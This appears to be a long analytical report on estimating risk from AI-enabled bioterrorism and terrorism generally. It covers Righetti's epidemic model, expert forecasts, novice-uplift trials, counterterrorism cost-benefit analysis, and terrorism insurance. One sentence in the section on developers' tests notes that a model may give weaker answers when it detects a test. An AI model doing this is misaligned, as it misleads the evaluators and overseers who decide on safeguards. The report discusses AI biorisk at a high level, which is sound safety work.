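In the model, the three groups together cause 0.0077 releases a year, or one every 130 years. With a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15%. (Righetti's summary tables label O as the share of people caught or stopped, but the chapter that derives O uses it as the share who succeed.) Biologists with doctorates make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

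The evidence for the factors varies widely. Righetti estimated A by scaling US statistics on degrees and household wealth up to the world. For L he relied mainly on judgement. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled people, but a later survey implied only about 11%. Much of that gap arises because the survey figure allows for attackers who give up. Righetti assumes that of those who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and one in twelve for a year. He checked this against bomb plots and, more loosely, against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships.

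Historical frequencies matter most for O. In a database of attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of 581 attempts (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 of 48 (21%) succeeded. Righetti notes that such a database probably misses more failures than successes. He also looked at 32 plots against US presidents, two of which injured their target, and 23 elaborate heists, five of which failed. Because it is unclear which reference class is right, he used the success rate of the heists as an upper limit and that of the presidential plots as a lower limit.

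He writes that he raised O to 50% for people without doctorates, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable, but the table behind his results uses 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline only to 0.19%, but it would nearly double the risk in his main AI scenario, in which people without doctorates matter much more.

For E, Righetti multiplied his estimates of the probability that a suitable virus is known, that the attacker would choose it and that it would spread despite countermeasures. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He set D at 2.5 million deaths, based on natural epidemics since 1600, another historical record with a heavy tail. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but the average falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if epidemics that killed more than 100 million people are left out.

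### Estimating intent from ordinary terrorism

Intent, the R in the model, has the least evidence. Righetti found two people in thirty years who might have pursued a contagious virus if they had been able to, which he converted to about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Plots against US presidents suggested 0.1 per million. Multiplying the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by the rate at which such people turn violent gave figures as low as 0.00002. Some survey answers were as high as 100, five million times that figure. Righetti gave past cases more weight than the survey and settled on 0.03 for graduates and 0.3 for biologists with doctorates.

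The presidential comparison depends heavily on whose person-years are counted. Righetti divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but the US population has accumulated roughly 18 billion since 1945, so his figure must refer to a much smaller group. Dividing by the whole population's total gives about 0.002 plots per million person-years, a fiftieth of his estimate.

Ordinary terrorism offers a larger record. Rose Hadshar, who later compiled case histories for Righetti, calculated attack rates for many groups in *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar 2022). She divided the average yearly number of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database for 2010–2019 by the number of people in each group. The rate was 1.45 attacks per million people a year worldwide and 0.3 per million in Western countries. Among the groups she examined, it ranged from 0.01 per million for American environmental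 activists to 57 per million for Northern Irish nationalists.

Righetti's rate for biologists with doctorates is also 0.3 per million. Taken literally, this means such a biologist is about as likely to try to start an epidemic as an average Westerner is to carry out a terrorist attack of any kind, though the comparison is rough because Hadshar counted attacks rather than attackers. That seems high, because most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Hadshar points out that groups like al-Qaeda and the IRA had political goals that they could not achieve if everyone died, so attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer than terrorism in general.

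The anthrax letters are the best argument for a rate that high. If a biologist with a doctorate sent them, there has been one case in roughly four million person-years since 2001, or about 0.25 per million. But anthrax is not contagious, so the case may not belong in the reference class, and without it there are no cases.

Rates of ordinary terrorism are therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on intent than as an estimate of it, and even that limit could be too low. The United States has about 0.3 publicly known ricin incidents a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use ricin. Intent may also grow as success becomes easier. If so, a rate from decades when almost nobody could make a virus would understate intent.

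Multiplying averages also assumes that ability and willingness are independent. Suppose 10% of a group of 1,000 people are able to carry out an attack and 10% are willing. If the two traits are independent, about ten people have both. If everyone who is able is also willing, 100 people have both, and if trained people have too much to lose, there could be none. Righetti partly accounts for this by giving biologists a higher rate of intent, but he does not model how ability and intent are related within each group.

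Users' questions give AI companies a new source of evidence on intent to cause harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which scientists used its chatbot, Claude, for worrying biological research. Such cases show what trained people are working on, but they can't be used to estimate a rate of intent unless someone establishes how many of those people meant to cause harm.

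### What AI changes in the model

Righetti's main scenario supposes that AI reaches two thresholds. It would have to raise the share of science graduates in a randomised trial who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated as satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

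The trial result alone would not produce a rise that large. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates, raises the rate for people without science degrees to 1%, and doubles the share of people without doctorates who try. He leaves O unchanged, reasoning that better plans would roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who get through the laboratory stage. The next table adds the changes one at a time, using his central estimates.

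| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success rises to 40% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for everyone else | 0.68% |
| Intent doubles among people without doctorates | 1.13% |

The last figure is slightly above the 1.05% that Righetti got by simulation. Only about a third of the rise comes from the result the trial would measure, and nearly half comes from the assumption that intent doubles. That assumption is plausible, because people may be more willing to attempt something that looks achievable, but no laboratory trial can test it.

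The results varied widely when Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor at random from its plausible range. For the baseline, 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 1.4% a year, and for the AI scenario, 90% fell between 0.15% and 12.75%. Most of the uncertainty is about factors that appear in both calculations, so a high baseline would usually go with a high figure for the AI scenario. The overlap between the two ranges therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

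Righetti's headline figures are medians, but a planner who is unsure of the hazard should use the mean, because the probability of an epidemic next year is the average over all possible values of the hazard. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about 0.35% for the baseline and 2.6% for the AI scenario. The difference is larger for deaths, where Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and the mean would be nearer 8,000. Grilo and his critics also disagreed over whether to use the median or the mean.

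### What other forecasters expected

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to review the model and enter their own estimates. Across all eleven, the median probability was 0.1% a year for the baseline and 0.6% for the AI scenario, a sixfold rise, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's own estimates. For some factors, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

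The similar medians support Righetti's estimates less than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before they answered, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this risk and accepted it to give reviewers more detailed information. The specialists did differ from him on one important estimate, the number of people able to make and use a virus in the AI scenario. Their median was 350,000, about a third of his 981,000.

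The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters, none of whom had seen Righetti's estimates. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This question covers more causes than Righetti's model, which includes only individuals and very small groups, but it sets a threshold for deaths ten times as high.

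| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. AI enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus should be far more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the median expert's risk estimate was slightly lower under that condition. The difference may only be noise, but it suggests that the experts were expressing a general sense of raised danger rather than working out what each condition would imply. The last row is more encouraging. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two safeguards together brought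 the estimate close to the baseline, whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the virus.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Someone who took the survey at face value would now put the risk at 1.5% a year. That inference is sound only if the test measures the kind of help an attacker would need, which researchers have since examined in a laboratory.

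Righetti used this survey's answers to set several of his model's factors and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants, so the survey is not independent evidence for his model.

### Whether AI helps novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks representing the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

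AI did seem to help with intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI than without it. A later analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial does not quite rule out Righetti's AI scenario. At the upper end of the 95% interval for the main result, the AI group's completion rate would be 2.6 times the internet group's, or about 17%, which is eleven percentage points higher. The internet group's 6.6% completion rate also bears on his baseline, which assumes that 1% of science graduates could make a virus. Using 6.6% instead would double the yearly probability to 0.33%. But that substitution overstates attackers' chances, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory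 and most participants stayed to the end, whereas Righetti expects most attackers to give up within a few months.

Many experts had expected a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial. Specialists thus seem to have underestimated how soon AI would do well on biology tests and overestimated how much that would help people in the lab. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, described the same pattern in a post for the AI evaluator METR (2026). By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

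Novices gain much more from AI on tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This made them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

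The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Bad advice therefore held the novices back as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and newer models are reducing that problem. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But 144 of the 153 novices failed in a well-equipped laboratory. Another trial with current models would show how many of those failures better advice would have prevented.

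Developers' own tests are mostly less demanding. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Reflection's Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection accepts that the trial could not measure practical skill. The comparison also measures only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3. Such comparisons could miss a large total increase across a series of releases that each add little.

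Anthropic has tested whether AI improves the written plans of people attempting such tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles developers' results up to April 2026. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the reversal could be due to chance. A model may also give weaker answers when it detects a test, which would make it look less helpful than it is.

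### Why some researchers decline to give a number

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find a common limit at which every AI company would have to add safeguards. Like Righetti, they multiplied the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per attack. They proposed a limit for cyberattacks, where they could compare their assumptions with recorded incidents and with AI models' performance on simulated company networks. They concluded that there was too little evidence to set one for biological attacks. Nobody has observed any of the three quantities for a sophisticated modern biological attack, so the model cannot be back-tested, and they describe its probabilities as "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors".

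They also warn against multiplying probabilities too mechanically. If a step can be completed in two independent ways, each with a 20% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 36% chance of completing it, and a model that includes only one way will understate the risk. Righetti's factors are broader and in principle cover every route. This avoids some of the problem but makes each factor harder to estimate.

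A 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or methodologically weak. The 2026 laboratory trial addresses part of their objection to the methods, since it randomised participants and had an analysis plan registered in advance. The review also found that the AI models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk, but that finding is out of date.

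*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general difficulty. Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis for reactors and aircraft, where they can largely list the possible failures in advance, but general-purpose AI has too many uses for such a list to be complete. Righetti's model covers one kind of attacker and one kind of weapon, and he suggests treating its result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. That is reasonable if his estimate for this scenario is about right, but the model could overestimate this risk even though it leaves out others.

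Waiting will not settle the question, because the chance of twenty years without such an epidemic is 97% at Righetti's baseline and 81% in his AI scenario. Researchers can learn more quickly by studying individual factors, as JASON recommended, and L is the easiest to test. But Righetti attributes most of the width of his intervals to uncertainty about intent among biologists with doctorates and about the severity of the worst epidemics, so even a perfect measurement of L would leave the yearly probability very uncertain.

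The ratio between his two scenarios is more dependable than either probability. E and D cancel out because they are the same in both. Any error that makes intent too high or too low by the same factor in every group also cancels out. If AI does not change anyone's intent, the ratio is about four and a half instead of seven. A company deciding whether to restrict a model can use that ratio to some extent, but a government comparing epidemics with other dangers also needs the baseline, which nobody can check.

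## Using the estimates in security spending, insurance and risk comparisons

Governments have to set security budgets and insurers premiums without knowing which estimate of the hazard is right. Mueller and Stewart think the record of past deaths is a good enough guide for governments, and conclude that the United States spends far too much on counterterrorism. Insurers have the same record but rely on it less, because one attack unlike any in the past could bankrupt them.

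### Terrorism and bathtubs

In the United States, 431 people drowned in bathtubs in 2011, a yearly risk of 1 in 725,000. Mueller and Stewart compare this with the risk of dying in a terrorist attack and point out that governments do very little to prevent bathtub drownings. They think societies tend to accept a hazard that kills fewer than about one person in a million a year, even if it brings no benefit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Mueller is a senior fellow, puts the limit at 1 in 1 million or perhaps 1 in 2 million.

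Whether terrorism falls below that limit depends on the years counted. Mueller and Stewart give the figures for 1970–2016, 2001 and 2002–2016, and the other two rows can be calculated from their totals.

| Period | Deaths from terrorism in the US | Average per year | Yearly risk | Compared with bathtub drownings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | 364 | 12 | About 1 in 20 million | 4% |
| 2001 | 2,982 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 | 7 times |
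| 2002–2016 | 117 | 8 | 1 in 39 million | 2% |
| 2001–2016 | 3,099 | 194 | About 1 in 1.6 million | 46% |
| 1970–2016 | 3,463 | 74 | 1 in 4 million | 18% |

Starting the count in 2001 instead of 2002 makes the estimated risk about 25 times as high, which puts it in the range that includes Cato's limit. An analyst using this method at the end of 2000 would have expected about 12 deaths a year, not far from the later average of 8, but there were 2,982 deaths in 2001.

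Even the average for the years after 9/11 has been unstable. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) gave a total of 19 people killed by Islamist extremists in the United States since 9/11, or fewer than two a year. Four years later, Mueller and Stewart put the average at six a year. Much of the increase came from the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 49 people.

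For terrorism to kill as many people as bathtubs, very large attacks would have to add an average of about 423 deaths a year to the roughly eight from ordinary attacks. If each very large attack killed 3,000 people, the hazard would have to be about 14% a year, and the chance of the 25 years since 2001 passing without one would be only 3%. The record therefore supports the comparison well if very large attacks are the size of 9/11. But under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted, attacks at least that large kill about 9,600 people on average. A hazard of 4.4% a year would then be enough, and the record alone can't rule that out, because there would be a 33% chance of 25 years without such an attack.

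### Three objections and the replies

Critics of the bathtub comparison say that terrorists, unlike bathtubs, try to become more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart reply that terrorists in the West have had plenty of time to do so and have mostly failed. They cite a study by Mitchell Silber, which found that al-Qaeda's central leadership had commanded only two major plots against the West since 9/11: the attempted shoe bombing of an airliner in 2001 and the plan to destroy transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in 2006. Both plots failed. Mueller and Stewart also ask why al-Qaeda never organised a shooting like the one in Mumbai in 2008, which needed few people and little money.

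This is better evidence than a low death toll, because it concerns what the attackers were able to do. But it is mostly about al-Qaeda, and within a couple of years Islamic State became far more dangerous. The description of 9/11 as an aberration also predates the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 40% as many people.

A second group of critics argues that averages mean little when a few enormous events dominate the total, and in some of the fitted curves the average does not exist. Mueller and Stewart answer that tornado deaths can also vary twentyfold from year to year and that analysts still study them. This comparison understates the difficulty, because the death toll from terrorism in 2001 was more than 350 times the average annual toll of the next fifteen years, and that one year accounts for 86% of the deaths in 47 years.

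The hardest objection to answer is that the death toll is low because security works. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 plots by Islamist extremists to attack targets in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form, killing people in ten, and the authorities stopped the other 97. Most of the plotters who were stopped were amateurs, and Mueller and Stewart estimate that without the arrests the toll might have risen from six deaths a year to 12 or perhaps 18.

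A rough check gives a somewhat higher figure. Six deaths a year over 16 years is 96 deaths, or about 3.6 for each plot carried out. If the 97 foiled plots had been equally deadly, there would have been about 28 deaths a year, still only a fifteenth of the number of bathtub drownings. This is a strong reply to former Vice President Dick Cheney's suggestion that security measures had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives.

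It is a weaker reply to the claim that security prevented one very large attack. If one of the 97 plots had succeeded and killed 3,000 people, the average would have risen by nearly 190 deaths a year. The foiled plots may also have been more ambitious than the others, and the list leaves out anyone whom security deterred from starting a plot. Mueller and Stewart doubt that there were many such people, because shopping malls and trains are easy to attack and determined terrorists would have turned to them. That argument works for ordinary attacks but less well for one like 9/11, which needed airliners and foreign operatives. Mueller and Stewart accept that the no-fly list and similar measures have helped keep such operatives out.

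They also note that the United Kingdom spends about half as much on counterterrorism as the United States, in proportion to its size, yet has had the same number of terrorism deaths, six a year. But the UK has about a fifth of the US population, and in their own table the British risk for 2002–2016 is 1 in 11.8 million, more than three times the American risk. The comparison supports neither side, because the difference might reflect a greater threat instead of weaker security.

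### How many attacks a measure must prevent

Break-even analysis starts without an estimate of the hazard. The analyst divides the yearly cost of a measure by the loss from one attack to get the number of attacks the measure must prevent each year to pay for itself. Someone then has to judge whether that number is plausible.

Mueller and Stewart put domestic counterterrorism spending at $115 billion a year. They estimate that the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, cost about $5 billion in total, so the spending would have to prevent 23 such attacks a year to break even. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing cost up to $500 million, and the spending would have to prevent 230 attacks of that size a year. For attacks like 9/11, which they estimate cost $250 billion, it would have to prevent about one every two years.

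These totals include lost tourism, disrupted business and the effects of fear. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, an earlier paper by Mueller and Stewart, explains that they prefer to value each life at a standard figure and add the indirect costs case by case. The alternative is to value deaths from terrorism more highly because people dread them more. A study for the Department of Homeland Security doubled the usual figure for this reason.

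Their best-known result is that counterterrorism would have to save 11,797 lives a year to justify its cost, if saved lives are the only benefit counted. It comes from the Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending*, which divided total spending of $2.83 trillion for 2002–2017 by 16 years and by $15 million per life. The total came from a report by the Stimson Center, another think tank, and included about $1.7 trillion in military spending, mostly on the wars that followed 9/11. Excluding the wars and foreign aid lowers the result to 4,077 lives a year.

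Others have made the same calculation with different inputs. In *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11*, the security specialist Schneier (2011) assumed lower spending and a lower value per life. The Cato Institute (2022) counted only domestic spending.

| Estimate | Spending per year | Value of a life | Lives that spending must save each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Stewart, including wars | $177 billion | $15 million | 11,797 |
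| Schneier | $100 billion | $10 million | 10,000 |
| Cato Institute, 2022 | About $72 billion | $15 million | 4,800 |
| Cato Institute, homeland security only | $61 billion | $15 million | 4,077 |

Counting only deaths greatly raises the number of lives that homeland security spending must save to break even. Mueller and Stewart estimate that 9/11 caused $250 billion in losses, of which the lives lost account for only $25 billion. If the spending prevented attacks of that kind and all $250 billion counted, it would break even by preventing one about every four years. That would save roughly 730 lives a year, a sixteenth of the headline figure.

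One such attack every four years is still a lot to claim, so the budget as a whole remains hard to justify. Some parts of it may still be worthwhile. A locked cockpit door, for example, may be worth far more than it costs even if the last billion spent on surveillance is worth nothing. Mueller and Stewart want officials to weigh the benefits of each new measure against its cost. They cite a 2017 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that the Transportation Security Administration had no coherent way to compare the cost and effectiveness of its measures.

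### How insurers estimate the hazard

Before September 2001, standard commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). After the attacks, that coverage almost disappeared, and insurers began to pay for models of the risk. Gordon Woo built one of the first at Risk Management Solutions, which models catastrophes for insurers.

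Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* splits the risk into the hazard and the damage a given attack would do. Estimating the damage is mainly an engineering problem. In 2003, for example, a car bomb exploded about 25 metres short of the entrance to a Jakarta hotel. Blast modelling suggested that the loss would have been 50% larger if the bomb had exploded at the door.

For the hazard, Woo rejects a constant rate, as the National Research Council's committee later did, at least for what he calls macroterrorism, meaning attacks that kill 500 people or cost more than $1 billion. Governments tighten security after such an attack, and terrorists may wait until it relaxes. In his simplest model, a country is either relaxed or alert, and large attacks succeed only when it is relaxed. If they then succeed at a rate U, and alertness wears off at a rate V, the long-run frequency is

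UV/(U + V).

Suppose that U is 0.5 a year and V is 0.1. The country waits two years on average for an attack and then stays alert for ten, so it suffers one attack every 12 years. Staying alert for 20 years instead would lengthen that interval to 22 years, while doubling the attackers' rate of success in relaxed periods would shorten it only to 11. An analyst who counted past attacks would estimate a hazard of about 8% a year, but the true hazard is 50% when the country is relaxed and zero when it is alert. Nor could the analyst use a quiet decade after an attack to estimate the danger once security slackened.

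Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, inferred that three or more major attacks at separate times in one year were extremely unlikely. Between June and August 2014, Islamic State carried out three massacres in Iraq that meet his threshold of 500 deaths. The Iraqi government had lost control of the territory and couldn't tighten security there. Woo's model seems suited to countries where the state can respond, which also contain most insured property.

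Woo's model also has to estimate where an attack would happen. Specialists rank cities into tiers and targets into types by their appeal to terrorists, and the probability P of an attack on a given target follows

log P = a − b₁C − b₂T,

where C is the tier of the city and T is the rank of the target type. Each step down a ranking divides the probability by a constant factor. The two b values come from past attacks where there are enough of them and from expert judgement where there are not. Because terrorists substitute easier targets for protected ones, the model moves some of the probability away from the most famous buildings. Substitution can also mislead an insurer about its own success. Woo expects good security at insured properties to push attacks towards public places such as railways, so insurers' losses could fall while the danger to the public stayed the same.

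### Limits on exposure and the federal backstop

An insurer can rely less on estimates of the hazard if it limits how much it could lose in one attack. Suppose it covers twenty buildings, each worth $100 million, within a few hundred metres of a likely target. One large bomb might cost it $2 billion. If it insures only five of the buildings, the most it can lose is $500 million, whatever the probability of a bomb. Woo attributes part of the insurance industry's 9/11 losses to its failure to track such concentrations.

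Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the price of insurance. Woo reports that investors in a proposed catastrophe bond, who would lose their money if a large attack occurred, might want a yearly return of 12–20%. If safe bonds paid 2%, these investors would break even on average if the yearly chance of such an attack were about 9–15%, several times the 2.5% implied by one attack like 9/11 in 40 years. Woo thought the proposed return was not based on any quantitative analysis of the risk. By 2005 nobody had issued such a bond for terrorism in the United States.

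Even an insurer that trusts its model may be unwilling to risk ruin. Woo therefore expected cautious insurers to continue to need government support, which Congress had provided through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Hemenway (2026) explains in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the programme pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses pass a threshold. Insurers still bear a deductible and a share of the losses.

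The programme has never paid out. By the 3/T rule, 24 years without a qualifying attack are consistent with a hazard of up to about 12% a year, so the lack of claims is a weak argument for ending it. Congress has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed an extension in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15. The Senate passed its own on 28 September. Both would add seven years, but *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that they differ on key thresholds. The House has scheduled the Senate's bill for Tuesday 8 December, according to *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (Newsroom America, 2026).

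### Choosing when the hazard is uncertain

A government can't cap its exposure as an insurer can, but it can still choose between security measures without settling on one probability of attack. Suppose an attack would cost $250 billion and the only evidence is one such attack in 40 years, which gives a 95% interval of 0.06% to 14% a year for the hazard. One possible measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the hazard, and another costs $10 billion a year and cuts it by 90%. The table gives the yearly cost of each option, including expected losses from attacks, in billions of dollars.

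| Option | Hazard 0.06% | Hazard 2.5% | Hazard 14% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0.2 | 6.3 | 35.0 | 21.5 |
| $1 billion measure | 1.1 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| $10 billion measure | 10.0 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 9.9 |

Someone who wants to minimize expected cost averages all the hazards they think possible and picks the option that is cheapest at that average. They would choose the $1 billion measure if the average is 2.5%, but do nothing if it is 0.5%. The choice therefore depends on their opinion about the hazard, and a single attack provides little evidence on which to base that opinion.

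A break-even threshold shows when that opinion matters. The $1 billion measure pays for itself if the hazard is above 0.8% a year, which is well inside the interval, so people who accept the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether to buy it. If a measure that halved the hazard cost $50 million, it would break even at 0.04%, below the whole interval. If it cost $20 billion, it would break even at 16%, above the whole interval. Officials could therefore approve the $50 million measure and reject the $20 billion one without agreeing on the hazard.

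Officials could also look for an option that does reasonably well across the whole range. Regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option at the same hazard. The $1 billion measure has the smallest maximum regret, at $5 billion. Brown and Cox instead advise choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which is the $10 billion measure because it costs least if the hazard is 14%. Neither rule requires a best estimate, but both depend heavily on the top of the range. If officials extended the range to the 20% a year that Garwin suggested for a nuclear explosion, the $10 billion measure would also have the smallest maximum regret. Because one alarming forecast could determine the choice, officials would need to justify the range as carefully as a single estimate.

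### What a policy estimate should disclose

Readers can judge an estimate only if they know how it was produced. Nowrasteh (2024) gives the period, 1975–2023, in the subtitle of *Terrorism and Immigration* and limits the analysis to foreign-born attackers. Few headline figures come with this much detail. The table lists what an official would need to know about Mueller and Stewart's figure of 1 in 39 million.

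| What to disclose | For the figure of 1 in 39 million |
|---|---|
| Period | 2002–2016; starting a year earlier makes the risk about 25 times as high |
| Reference class | Terrorism of every ideology inside the United States |
| Counting rule | Incidents in the Global Terrorism Database that meet all three of its optional criteria and are almost certainly terrorism, plus major attacks from 2016 |
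| Interval | Fifteen years without another 9/11 are consistent with a hazard of up to 20% a year |
| Assumed defences | Airport screening, locked cockpit doors, the no-fly list and policing as they were in those years |
| Triggers for revision | A sharp rise in plots, a new group able to send trained attackers, or the removal of a major defence |

Mueller and Stewart state the period, the reference class and the counting rule, but give no uncertainty interval. The counting rule matters even for recent years. The Cato Institute counted 172 deaths for 2002–2017, while Mueller and Stewart counted 117 for a period only one year shorter.

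A trigger is most useful if the analyst sets it in advance and ties it to something more frequent than very large attacks. The 124 plots average just under eight a year. At a constant rate, a year with 16 or more would occur less than once a century. There were about two dozen in 2016, so a trigger set at 16 would have prompted a review that year. The reviewers would have had to find out whether more people were planning attacks or the police were running more stings.
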